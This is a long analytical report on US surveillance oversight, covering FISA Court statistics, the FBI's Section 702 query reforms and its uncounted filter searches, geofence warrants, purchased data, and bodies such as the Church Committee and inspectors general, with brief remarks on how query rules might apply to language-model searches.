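| FISA Court decisions on surveillance and searches | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
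| Applications decided | 307 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

In March 2026 James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISA court, rejected the criticism that the court was a "rubber stamp". *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports his estimate that judges require changes to about 20% of applications. They ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not the target's wife, will use a particular computer.

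That percentage is hard to interpret. It includes modifications as small as a new reporting requirement, which lets the surveillance go ahead. It also leaves out cases where the government added evidence to its application after the court questioned it, even though those questions may have made a real difference.

An approval rate close to 100% could mean that judges sign everything they receive, or that they reject weak applications so reliably that agents have learned not to submit them.

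Even a court's refusal may not restrain the government. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) describes a 1981 case in which the Justice Department asked the court to approve a physical search while arguing that the court had no power to do so. The court agreed that it lacked the power. The department maintained that the president could then order such searches without the court, and Congress did not bring them under FISA until the 1990s.

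Other refusals do restrain agencies. ODNI disclosed that in January 2025 the court denied an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique. After appointing an outside lawyer to address the legal issues, the court found that the FBI had not shown probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each place or facility the bureau wanted to monitor.

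### Whether the evidence was accurate

Judges depend on the agency for the facts. The best-known failure concerns Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FBI suspected Page of working with Russia, and the FISA Court approved surveillance of him in October 2016 and renewed it three times.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court, for example, that Page had been an approved contact of another American agency and had given it information about some of the Russian contacts that now looked suspicious. An FBI lawyer altered an email to indicate that Page had not been a source for that agency, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no evidence that the agents who prepared the applications meant to mislead, but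 found their explanations unsatisfactory. The department later conceded that the last two applications had not established probable cause.

The Page case was politically charged, so it might not have been typical. The inspector general therefore examined 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices. FBI rules require agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported that the bureau could not find the file for four of the applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or statements without adequate support, averaging about 20 per application.

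The department disputed how much these problems mattered. Many involved wrong dates or missing paperwork, and an unsupported statement can still be true. After its own review, the department acknowledged 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four material, meaning they could have affected the court's decision. It said none had undermined the court's findings of probable cause. In the final audit, published in September 2021, the inspector general counted more than 400 failures to follow the file rules in the same applications. The inspector general also found that files were missing or incomplete for 183 of more than 7,000 applications approved since 2015.

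If the department is right, most approved applications were careless about details but sound on the main point. But checking a statement against its file can't reveal what the agent left out, and omissions were the worst problem in the Page applications. The audit is therefore good evidence about careless record-keeping but weaker evidence about whether judges had all the relevant facts.

The inspector general could carry out both reviews because the FBI had made written claims to a court before the surveillance began. A warrant is useful for creating this record even when the judge approves a bad application. But the record helped only after the surveillance had taken place, and the audit of the other 29 files might never have happened without the political dispute over Page.

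### Searches that begin with a place

To get an ordinary warrant, police name a suspect or a place and explain why a search should produce evidence. With a geofence warrant, they draw a boundary around a crime scene, require a technology company to provide data on every phone inside it at the time of the crime, and then look for a suspect among the phones' owners.

Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Its Location History service had been recording the location of users' phones about every two minutes, for purposes unrelated to policing. The number of warrants seems to have grown so quickly because this capability was available, and it grew even though police were going to judges for approval.

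*Chatrie* began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in May 2019. The police had no suspect, but they had footage of a man who seemed to be talking on a phone. A magistrate approved a warrant for a circle with a 150-metre radius, which also included a church. Google first supplied an hour of location data, without names, for 19 users. The police then chose nine of them and obtained two hours of data, including movements outside the circle. Finally, they chose three to identify, including Okello Chatrie.

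In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had argued that two hours of movements were too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, replied that even a short period could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the limit gave little protection when officials could choose any two hours from a record of everywhere the person had been. The Court also rejected the argument that users had given up their privacy by letting Google hold the data.

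Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and asked why two hours of digital tracking should count as a search when an officer following Chatrie for two hours would not. The majority answered that police must decide in advance to follow someone, whereas a location database lets them look back at the movements of people nobody suspected at the time. The distinction seems right, and it also applies to other searches of stored data.

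The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It left the appeals court to consider whether the police had met the requirements at each stage. The trial judge had found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence under the good-faith exception, because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant. The appeals court can reconsider whether that exception applies.

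Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled that at least the last two stages were unlawful. The warrant said that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" but did not say how, and it let them learn more about the people they chose without returning to the magistrate. The police first asked for additional data and account details for all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine users they then selected had travelled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital.

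Jackson's objection suggests how warrants could apply to AI. Suppose police ask a language model to search stored messages for anyone who discussed a robbery. A judge could approve the question and the set of messages, and require police to return for approval before reading a particular person's messages or learning their name. Otherwise a single approval might let officers, or the model, choose whom to investigate from thousands of people. No court in *Chatrie* ruled on this kind of AI search, but the search in that case raises the same problem.

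In July 2025, before the Supreme Court ruled, Google began storing Location History on users' devices instead of its own servers, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Apple, Uber and other companies have also received such warrants, but only Google was known to respond. Its change in storage therefore probably prevented more of these searches than any judge did, although another company could build a similar database.

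### Buying data

An agency may be able to buy data that it would otherwise need a warrant to demand. Many phone apps pass users' locations to advertising companies, and data brokers combine the records and sell them. When a broker sells willingly, the agency doesn't need a court order, so it doesn't have to show a judge evidence about a particular person.

In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to search the data for Americans. It said its staff had done so five times in two and a half years. The NSA confirmed in letters released in January 2024 that it bought some records of Americans' internet activity. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that ICE and two other agencies had used purchased location data without completing the privacy assessments the law required.

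Officials argue that agencies should be able to buy, without a warrant, the same data any company can buy. A broker's other customers may include advertisers and foreign governments, so a warrant rule for American agencies alone would not make the data private. That is a good argument for regulating brokers, but not for exempting agencies from a warrant requirement. Unlike an advertiser, the government can arrest or deport people and combine the data with police files.

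*Chatrie* may weaken the legal case for these purchases, but it does not settle the question. The Court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in location data they generate through ordinary phone use. It is hard to see why that expectation should disappear when an app company sells the data. But in *Chatrie*, a warrant had compelled Google to hand over the records. The opinion sometimes refers to police demanding the information and sometimes to police accessing it. Buying data is a way of accessing it but not of demanding it, so government lawyers can argue that a purchase is not a search.

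In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not vote on it. Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, warned senators that if they restricted only Section 702, agencies could turn to looser authorities or buy the information. A stricter warrant rule might then reduce warrant applications without reducing surveillance.

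### Warrants for searching data already collected

The dispute over U.S.-person queries concerns data the government already holds. In 2011, officers arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a U.S. permanent resident, as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from earlier Section 702 surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

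A federal appeals court held in 2019 that the government had lawfully collected Hasbajrami's messages with foreign targets. But the court said that searching the stored messages for information about an American was a separate event under the Fourth Amendment and had to be reasonable in itself. It compared the stored messages to a phone that police take during an arrest, which they may lawfully hold but normally need a warrant to search.

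The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to examine the searches. In December 2024 the trial judge became the first to rule that such queries normally require a warrant. The ruling was sealed until early the next year. The judge accepted that foreign-intelligence searches could be exempt if requiring a warrant would hinder them, but found the government had not shown this. Its queries had continued for many months, with no fast-moving threat.

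Hasbajrami still lost, because the searches dated from 2011, when agents could not have known that they needed a warrant. The judge applied the good-faith exception and allowed the evidence. A second appeal was pending in March 2026. The FISA Court held in 2024 that these queries do not require a warrant.

Even if the appeals court agrees with the trial judge, the effect may be narrow. The FISA Court could continue to approve the existing rules, while trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont could exclude evidence from queries made without a warrant. That would matter in prosecutions, but an analyst who never expects a case to reach trial would have less reason to change how they run queries.

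Agencies object that warrants would be too slow. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators during confirmation hearings that a warrant requirement was incompatible with protecting Americans in real time. The number of searches adds to the difficulty. ODNI counted about 15,000 U.S.-person query terms across four agencies in 2025, nearly 60 times the number of surveillance and search applications that the FISA Court decided.

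An emergency exception would answer much of the objection about speed. *Chatrie* confirms that police can search location data without a warrant when a situation is urgent enough. Congress could also require a warrant only when an analyst wants to read what a query has found, so searches with no results would never reach a judge. The remaining applications might still require more judges, but Congress can add them if it thinks the protection is worth the cost.

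The agencies have a stronger argument about evidence. ODNI says they often run a query as the first step in assessing a threat, before they could show probable cause. A warrant rule would block those queries altogether. In some cases the rule would hurt the person it was meant to protect, such as an innocent engineer targeted by foreign hackers.

Supporters of a warrant reply that the Fourth Amendment is supposed to prevent officials from reading someone's messages to find out whether there is a reason to suspect them. An exception for people who consent would cover many victims, although an agency can't ask for consent before it knows whom to warn. In April 2024 a House amendment to require warrants, except with consent, in emergencies and for some searches for malicious software, failed on a tie vote of 212 to 212.

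A looser exception could defeat the purpose of the warrant requirement. Critics of the Hasbajrami decision point out that the judge treated searches of Section 702 data as serving national security, so the government might avoid a warrant in future just by explaining why it could not wait. A narrow exception for emergencies, with a judge reviewing each use soon afterwards, would be harder to abuse.

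A warrant requirement also has to be enforced. From 2018 to 2024, Section 702 required the FBI to obtain a court order before reading the results of queries in a small group of criminal investigations. According to Goitein, the bureau never complied. A system that withheld the results until someone entered a court order would have been more effective than relying on each agent to recognise when the rule applied.

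### Binding refusals in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance, an arrangement known as the "double lock". Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must normally approve the decision before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the oversight body, but cannot overrule the refusal. In urgent cases the surveillance can begin at once, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days.

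The double lock also applies to bulk warrants, which let agencies collect many people's communications without naming each person. The commissioner can examine whether the purposes are necessary and the intrusion proportionate, but can't weigh evidence about every person affected. A British bulk warrant therefore requires a neutral judge's review and a record made in advance, but doesn't make the agency choose its targets one at a time. That is still more judicial control than Americans have over collection under Executive Order 12333.

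The Netherlands created a similar check in 2018. After a minister approves the use of an intrusive power, a commission called the TIB decides whether the approval is lawful. At least two of its three members must have experience as judges. If the TIB finds the approval unlawful, the agency cannot use the power.

The Dutch TIB has rejected a few per cent of requests, and British commissioners a smaller share. These rates are not comparable with the FISA Court's 39%, which consists mostly of modifications and includes drafts that the government never formally filed. British and Dutch ministers also approve requests before the reviewers see them, and may have turned down the weakest ones.

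The Dutch agencies' reaction is better evidence that the TIB restrained them. They complained that its checks were too rigid for operations against foreign hackers, who can change servers faster than an agency can obtain a new approval. The government proposed a law that moved some of these checks from before an operation to during it, and from the TIB to another oversight body. Bert Hubert, a member of the TIB, resigned in protest in 2022. The law took effect in July 2024. It also lets ministers appeal against the TIB's refusals to the country's highest administrative court.

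## Internal rules and audits: the FBI's searches of Section 702 data

Officials can search Section 702 data for Americans' messages without a warrant in most cases. They must follow rules that the executive branch writes and the FISA Court approves each year, and Justice Department lawyers check whether they do. The FBI's searches are the best-measured test of such rules, because the government has published yearly counts from before and after it tightened the rules. The counts fell steeply, but in 2024 the department's lawyers discovered a kind of search that nobody had been counting.

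### How the FBI came to search for Americans

The FBI put its Section 702 messages into systems that also held other material. One of these, DIVS, let staff search many databases at once and included Section 702 data in every search unless they opted out. An agent who looked up an American for an ordinary reason could therefore search foreigners' communications without meaning to. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the FBI chose this default so that staff would not miss information about a threat.

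The FBI was also the only agency allowed to search the data purely for evidence of a crime. Because it investigates crimes as well as foreign spies, its staff had more reasons than the NSA's to look up Americans.

Congress first required separate rules for searches in 2018, ten years after it enacted Section 702. Each agency then had to submit its rules to the FISA Court and keep a record of every search term that identified an American.

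### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

For several years after 2008, Justice Department audits found no serious problem with the FBI's searches, but from about 2016 they found a growing number that broke the rules. Many staff had misunderstood the main requirement, that specific facts must make a search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. Some had checked whole groups of people for anything suspicious without considering each person separately. The FBI's "batch job" tool made this easy because it let someone search for many terms at once with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

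In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's search rules, as staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI kept its search terms but did not mark which ones belonged to Americans (Benger, Chertoff and colleagues, 2019, *Summary*). It also did not require staff to write down why they expected a search to find foreign intelligence, although the NSA and CIA required this. The government objected that working out which terms belonged to Americans would delay investigations and discourage staff from searching. The court replied that it could not set a statute aside on policy grounds, and an appeals court upheld its ruling on record-keeping.

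The best-known violations came to light after that ruling. In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department reported that FBI staff had run a batch job on people arrested in connection with the protests and unrest of summer 2020, and others on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Staff had also searched for information about members of Congress and people suspected of taking part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In each case they lacked specific facts suggesting that the Section 702 data would contain what they were allowed to look for.

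Hannah James and Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center add journalists, political commentators and a state judge to the list, in an explainer reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026). They note that in March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 improper searches of data collected under FISA.

In September 2021, the FISA Court called the FBI's reading of the search standard "unreasonably lenient". The Justice Department had told the court that, in a three-month period, the FBI had run no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The court said this "strains credulity".

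Some of these violations were accidents. The department concluded that many staff did not know they were searching Section 702 data, because the software included it by default. The searches for protesters and donors look more like mission creep, since staff were using a store of foreigners' communications for background checks on Americans. They also look partly capability-driven, because a default setting and a bulk search tool had made such checks almost effortless, and staff needed neither a change in the law nor an order from a minister.

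### How the FBI tightened its rules

In 2019 the FBI changed its software to ask users whether each search term belonged to an American. If it did, the system hid any Section 702 messages until the user gave a reason. But users could pick the reason from a menu, and the FISA Court doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts. In late 2021 the FBI made users write the reason in their own words. Since September 2023 they have had to write it before running the search.

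Changing the default probably had the largest effect. In June and August 2021 the FBI reconfigured its two main systems to leave out Section 702 data unless the user chose to include it. From June 2021 a lawyer also had to approve any batch job of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023 every batch job. According to the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, auditors found tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021, but only a few after September 2023.

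In March 2022 the FBI added a stricter procedure for "sensitive" searches. The deputy director, the bureau's second-highest official, must approve a search for a politician, a political organisation or a journalist. A search for a religious organisation or its leaders needs only a lawyer's approval.

The FBI added penalties for breaking the rules in June 2023. An employee who does so through negligence loses access to the data until they have retrained and met an FBI lawyer, which some staff call "FISA jail". Repeated mistakes can lead to reassignment. The bureau refers reckless or deliberate misuse, such as looking up a romantic interest, to its internal investigators. Compliance also affects the bonuses and promotion prospects of field office leaders.

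In April 2024 Congress wrote many of these changes into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) and added new requirements. A supervisor or lawyer must approve every U.S.-person query in advance, except when someone's life or safety is at risk, and so far the FBI has let only lawyers give that approval. The Justice Department must audit every search that the FBI labels as a U.S.-person query, and its lawyers now examine these searches weekly. It had previously audited samples, and some small field offices went four years between reviews. The act also bans searches made only to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for material that the government must produce in court cases.

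Putting a rule into a statute prevents a future FBI director from revoking it, but it can also encourage the bureau to do no more than the statute requires. The FBI's 2022 procedure covered searches connected with universities, but the FBI dropped that requirement because RISAA did not mention them.

RISAA also bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batch jobs. Dan Bongino had not been a career FBI employee before he became deputy director in March 2025. The bureau told the inspector general that it had appointed him to a career position through its usual process, which would mean the ban did not apply to him. Bongino declined the inspector general's request for an interview.

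### What the counts show

The government counts searches over the 12 months to the end of November.

| Year | FBI U.S.-person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 figure is a poor baseline for measuring the decline because most of that year's searches came from a few batch jobs run by one user, who was looking for potential American victims of Russian hackers.

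The government has also changed how it counts searches. Half-yearly figures for 2021 in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff report add up to about 3.4 million, roughly 430,000 more than the total in the table, probably because the newer totals count each search term once, however often staff used it. This keeps repeated searches from inflating the total, but it also means that an American whose name is searched every week for a year counts the same as one whose name is searched once.

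RISAA may have helped to keep the number of searches low, but even measured from 2022, the reported number had fallen by more than half before the law passed. It then fell by 90% in 2024, but that counting year began almost five months before the law passed and shortly after the FBI had tightened several rules. Batch jobs had also declined sharply already. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the FBI reported 153 approved batch jobs from March to November 2022, but only two from September 2023 to May 2024.

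Compliance is high by the government's measure. Auditors found that 98.5% of the FBI's U.S.-person queries between April and November 2024 followed the rules, and *Section 702 By the Numbers*, a government fact sheet from March 2026, gives 98.9%. These percentages are limited evidence of good compliance, because most searches met the search standard even when compliance was poor. About 98.2% met it in reviews that the FISA Court discussed in April 2023, compared with 99.3% in the year after RISAA.

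The number of improper searches fell much more. Auditors found several thousand in 2022 and 2023 combined. The Justice Department audited 4,732 U.S.-person queries between RISAA's passage and March 2025, and only 31 failed to meet the search standard.

The FBI's searches of Americans' data rose by about a third in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). ODNI later called the increase slight. Sensitive searches rose much faster, from 227 to 839. Dick Durbin said in the Senate that nobody outside the FBI knew whom it had searched for, and accused the bureau under Kash Patel of being willing to target President Trump's political enemies.

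The FBI attributed the increase in sensitive searches to "significant operational need" and to staff becoming more familiar with the procedure, but it had not formally studied the causes. Officials can read the written reason for each search, but the public sees only the total, which doesn't show whether the searches were proper. An analyst might search for a candidate's name to find out whether foreign spies are trying to hack the campaign, or to find something damaging about the candidate.

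### A search that nobody counted

The FBI's main system for Section 702 data has included a "participants filter" since 2014. After an analyst ran a search, such as one for a foreign target's email address, the filter listed the people who had communicated with the target and, in at least one of its menus, showed how often each appeared. The analyst could then choose a person from the list, who might be an American, and read that person's communications with the target.

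The FBI treated this as a way of sorting results from a search it had already recorded. The system therefore let analysts choose an American without a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and it kept no record of the choice. An ordinary search for the same American's email address would have required the approval, the reason and a record.

Justice Department lawyers do not have access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it. During a field office review in August 2024, they noticed the filter and told the FISA Court. By February 2025 they had concluded that each use of the filter was a separate query, because the system ran a new search with the chosen person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off at the department's direction and later restored it with the usual prompts and a log.

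The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court recorded this conclusion in its March 2025 opinion and noted that the department had no historical data for checking past uses of the filter. The court still approved the programme for another year, finding that the agencies were likely to follow their rules well enough overall. ODNI (2025) released the opinion that September and mentioned the FBI's improved compliance in its announcement, but not the filter.

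The court also described problems that started in software. Automatic alerts in an FBI system may have run queries, and they marked some items in a way that could prevent their deletion. The bureau couldn't tell which marks the alerts had made. A coding error had also stopped another part of the FBI's system from deleting old emails and chats. The system kept more than 72 million items too long, including some collected under other parts of FISA, and staff opened 130,514 of them after their deletion date.

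An NSA system let analysts search Section 702 data for phone numbers and email addresses that the agency was already targeting under Executive Order 12333, without checking that each search met the Section 702 standard. This raised a problem about the purpose of the searches, because the order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does. The government argued that its internal policies made the two definitions match in practice. The court was not fully persuaded and asked for more information.

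A filtering problem arose again in March 2026, according to press accounts of a FISA Court opinion that is still secret. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises reports in the New York Times and the Washington Post that the FBI was using a second filtering tool without following RISAA's rules, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reported that the court renewed the programme for a year and required agencies to count the use of such a tool to look for Americans as a query, and that the administration planned to appeal against the ruling on filters.

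If these accounts are correct, the second tool is more troubling than the first. The original filter predated Congress's 2018 definition of a query, and overseers may have failed to reconsider it. By early 2025 the Justice Department knew a filter could run queries, yet the Brennan Center believes the department approved the second tool anyway. A confidential legal decision that such searches fell outside the rules would be a secret reinterpretation of the FBI's authority. But the second tool may have worked differently, for example by only rearranging messages already on an analyst's screen. Outsiders can't tell without seeing the legal opinion.

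### Has the FBI really become more careful?

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop that the 2024 reforms had "a dramatic effect". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff also see a real improvement, but they worry that lengthy forms, constant audits and the threat of discipline may discourage FBI staff from running searches that could reveal a threat.

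The evidence of over-caution is weak. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses described it to the department's Office of the Inspector General, but none of those who run searches said they were personally reluctant. Many searches find nothing, so staff may have decided that some were not worth the paperwork. Nobody has systematically studied the causes of the decline in searches.

Goitein doubts that the published figures show much, as does Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Goitein points out that the FBI did not count the filter searches, even though they met the legal definition of a query. Laperruque adds that the audits depend on the FBI to record its searches and on the Justice Department to police its own branch of government.

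Gerstell's reading is right only if staff did not replace many ordinary searches with uncounted filter searches. The filter's age supports this reading, because the counts already left out filter searches even when the totals were high. The omission would therefore create a false decline only if staff began to use the filter more. They had a reason to do so, since an ordinary search came to require a form and a lawyer's approval while the filter took a few clicks, but without records nobody can tell how many did.

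The privacy board's staff think the filter posed little risk because its results nearly always fell within those of the first search. Gerstell makes a similar point, though he acknowledges that no data show whether any of the filter searches broke the rules. An analyst using the filter saw far less than the whole database. But the first search might concern only a foreigner and so need no advance approval. The analyst could then use the filter to single out an American, which is the step the rules on U.S.-person queries are meant to control.

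The critics are right that the count for 2024 is incomplete. To show that serious misuse continued, they would also need evidence that staff used filters to look up Americans without a foreign-intelligence reason, and no such evidence is public. The Justice Department found no sign that staff had used the first filter for sensitive or crime-only searches, but it had no log to examine, so its finding is weak reassurance.

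Gerstell also relies on the number of official reviews that report a decline. Gerstell told CyberScoop that all of them present the numbers "without caveat", but the inspector general warned that the figures were approximations. The reviews also share much of their evidence. The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's audits, which the privacy board's staff also used, and did not assess individual searches. Agreement between these reviews therefore adds less confidence than if each had checked the searches itself.

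The audits also depend on correct labels. If an analyst labels an American's name as foreign, the approval requirement and the full audit don't apply. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 U.S.-person queries for the latest quarter, and 56 searches for Americans that an agency had labelled as foreign. Such errors were far more common in 2021, when auditors found more than 60,000 labelling mistakes, over 90% of which left an American without these protections.

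*A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, took the privacy board staff's findings as strong evidence that the administration was carrying out the reforms in good faith. But the staff published their report on 2 April 2026, a week before the New York Times described the new court opinion. The staff described the filter as a problem that the Justice Department had found and the FBI had fixed, which now looks too optimistic.

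The government's self-policing did catch the first filter, but only after it had been in use for ten years. Government lawyers discovered it by watching someone use the system, and had it switched off. The FBI's internal audit office for national security had three employees and three contractors during the inspector general's review, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In 2025 the bureau moved the office into another division and abolished its director's position. The Brennan Center describes this as dismantling the office, while the privacy board's staff say the office's work and staffing did not change. RISAA, as enacted, required the Justice Department's full audits only until April 2026.

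The fall in ordinary searches is very probably real, because the FBI changed its software and its staff almost stopped running batch jobs. It is much less certain that staff now read Americans' messages less often, because the count records search terms and staff can reach a message without entering one.

### What counts as a query

Every protection that RISAA added to U.S.-person queries depends on the FBI's definition of a query, which requires a search term. If officials decide that an action is not a query, it needs no written reason or approval, and the auditors never see it.

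Stricter rules on queries also make it more attractive to look for information without running one. The Justice Department has heard that some FBI staff read through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it. The privacy board's staff call this potentially inefficient, but it could also be worse for privacy than a search. Someone looking for one American's messages this way may read many other people's, and the query rules do not apply if they enter no search term.

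A broader rule could apply whenever an official opens an American's message, however they found it. Requiring approval each time would be impractical, because analysts constantly come across Americans when reading a foreign target's emails. Recording each message they open would be less burdensome, but the FBI's main system is old and hard to modify. In May 2025 ODNI concluded that the bureau lacked the resources to start, within a year, monitoring compliance in near real time.

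Justice Department lawyers assessed the filter by what the system did after the analyst clicked, and found that it ran a new search for a particular person's account. By the same reasoning, a language model that searches for an American's email address runs a U.S.-person query, even if the analyst asked only who was organising a protest. A model that reads every message and reports what it finds is harder to classify, because it might identify the same American without using a search term.

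## Oversight bodies: access, independence and power to stop

The Justice Department lawyers who discovered the FBI's uncounted filter searches work for the Attorney General, who also oversees the FBI. Oversight bodies are supposed to be more independent, and many can examine any practice that worries them, even if no rule mentions it.

An oversight body is more likely to limit mission creep if it can see what an agency is doing, if the officials it oversees can't remove its members, and if it can stop an activity it finds unlawful. The most important test of its success is whether the agency behaved differently after the body acted. This test is the hardest to apply because a critical report often coincides with newspaper stories, lawsuits and new laws that could also explain the change.

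### The Church Committee

Press reports of domestic spying led the Senate to set up a temporary committee in 1975 under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters inside the United States between 1953 and 1973, and that three telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of millions of telegrams. The FBI had gone beyond surveillance and tried to disrupt lawful political groups. It had also sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to commit suicide.

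The Church Committee reported in 1976 that intelligence activities tended to "expand beyond their initial scope". One programme began in 1945 to get foreign governments' messages from telegraph companies. In the early 1960s the companies moved to magnetic tape, which computers could sort, and the NSA began picking out telegrams of Americans on its watch lists, including some anti-war activists. The tapes made this practical, but demand from other agencies, which had supplied many of the names, also contributed.

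The Senate committee could demand secret documents, and no agency could dismiss its members, but it could not order an agency to end a programme. The NSA ended its telegram programme in May 1975, during the investigation. The CIA had stopped opening mail before the investigation began, and the FBI had formally ended its campaign against political groups in 1971, after burglars took files from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers.

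The committee had more influence through the institutions that followed it. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. Congress then passed FISA, which Donohue describes as the culmination of years of hearings on surveillance that had been subject to little or no oversight.

President Gerald Ford created the Intelligence Oversight Board, a small group that reviews possible violations for the president. Its authority depends on presidential orders, so each president can weaken or strengthen it. According to AllGov's *President's Intelligence Advisory Board and Intelligence Oversight Board*, an order by President George W. Bush in 2008 left it "something of a paper tiger", and President Barack Obama restored its authority the next year.

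### Inspectors general and national security letters

An inspector general audits and investigates a department from within, but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. Congress gave the Justice Department one in 1988 and the CIA one in 1989.

The Justice Department's inspector general measured how much the FBI's use of national security letters grew after the Patriot Act. These letters let the FBI demand phone, bank or credit records without a judge's approval. Before 2001, agents needed specific facts connecting the records to a foreign power or its agent. The Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to a national security investigation, and it let the heads of field offices sign the letters. The FBI made about 8,500 requests through these letters in 2000 and more than 56,000 in 2004.

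Congress ordered an audit of the FBI's national security letters when it renewed the Patriot Act. The inspector general's report, published in March 2007, covered 143,074 requests made from 2003 to 2005. Over those three years the FBI had reported 26 possible violations to the Intelligence Oversight Board. The auditors read just 77 investigation files, containing 293 letters, and found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported. One letter can contain several requests, and some of the errors came from phone companies that sent more than the FBI had asked for. Even so, the FBI had plainly missed most of its violations.

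The auditors also found at least 739 "exigent letters", in which agents cited an emergency to request phone companies' records immediately and usually promised that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency, and nobody had asked for a subpoena. This was mission creep by breaking the rules, because agents had turned an emergency exception into an ordinary way of getting records.

The FBI banned exigent letters that month, built a new system for tracking national security letters and created a compliance office. A further report in 2010 found that phone company employees had worked inside the FBI's offices and answered informal requests made by email, in conversation or on sticky notes. In 2014 the inspector general found that the FBI had carried out most of the recommendations and that compliance had improved.

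The 2010 report also revealed that Justice Department lawyers had just accepted a new legal theory that allowed the FBI to obtain some phone records without a formal demand or an emergency. The FBI said it did not plan to use the theory. If it had, it could have continued part of a practice the inspector general had criticised, under a secret reinterpretation of the law.

Inspectors general cannot stop an activity, and their access to records has not always been secure. From 2010 the FBI argued that some laws prevented it from giving certain records, such as grand jury material, to the inspector general reviewing it unless higher officials approved. The dispute lasted until 2016, when Congress settled it in the inspector general's favour.

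### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified material. It advises the president and Congress but can't block a programme.

The board's influence depends heavily on Congress. In January 2014 a majority of its members concluded that the bulk collection of phone records had no adequate legal basis, and Congress ended that programme the next year. The board deserves only part of the credit, because Edward Snowden's leaks and a court ruling added to the pressure to end it. In 2023 a majority recommended that the FISA Court approve U.S.-person queries individually, but Congress renewed Section 702 without that requirement.

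### Congressional intelligence committees

By law, US intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees depend on the agencies for this information, and the relationship can break down. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's detention programme.

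Members of an oversight body who learn of a problem may be unable to tell voters. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall knew from secret briefings about the bulk collection of phone records, but in 2011 they could only warn in general terms that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act in a way that would shock the public. They had access and no agency could remove them, but they could not persuade enough colleagues to change the law until leaks made the programme public.

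Party leaders can remove members of the congressional intelligence committees, although the agencies those committees oversee cannot. In January 2025 House Speaker Mike Johnson replaced Mike Turner as chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner told CBS News that Johnson had cited "concerns from Mar-a-Lago", President Trump's home in Florida. Johnson denied that the decision was Trump's.

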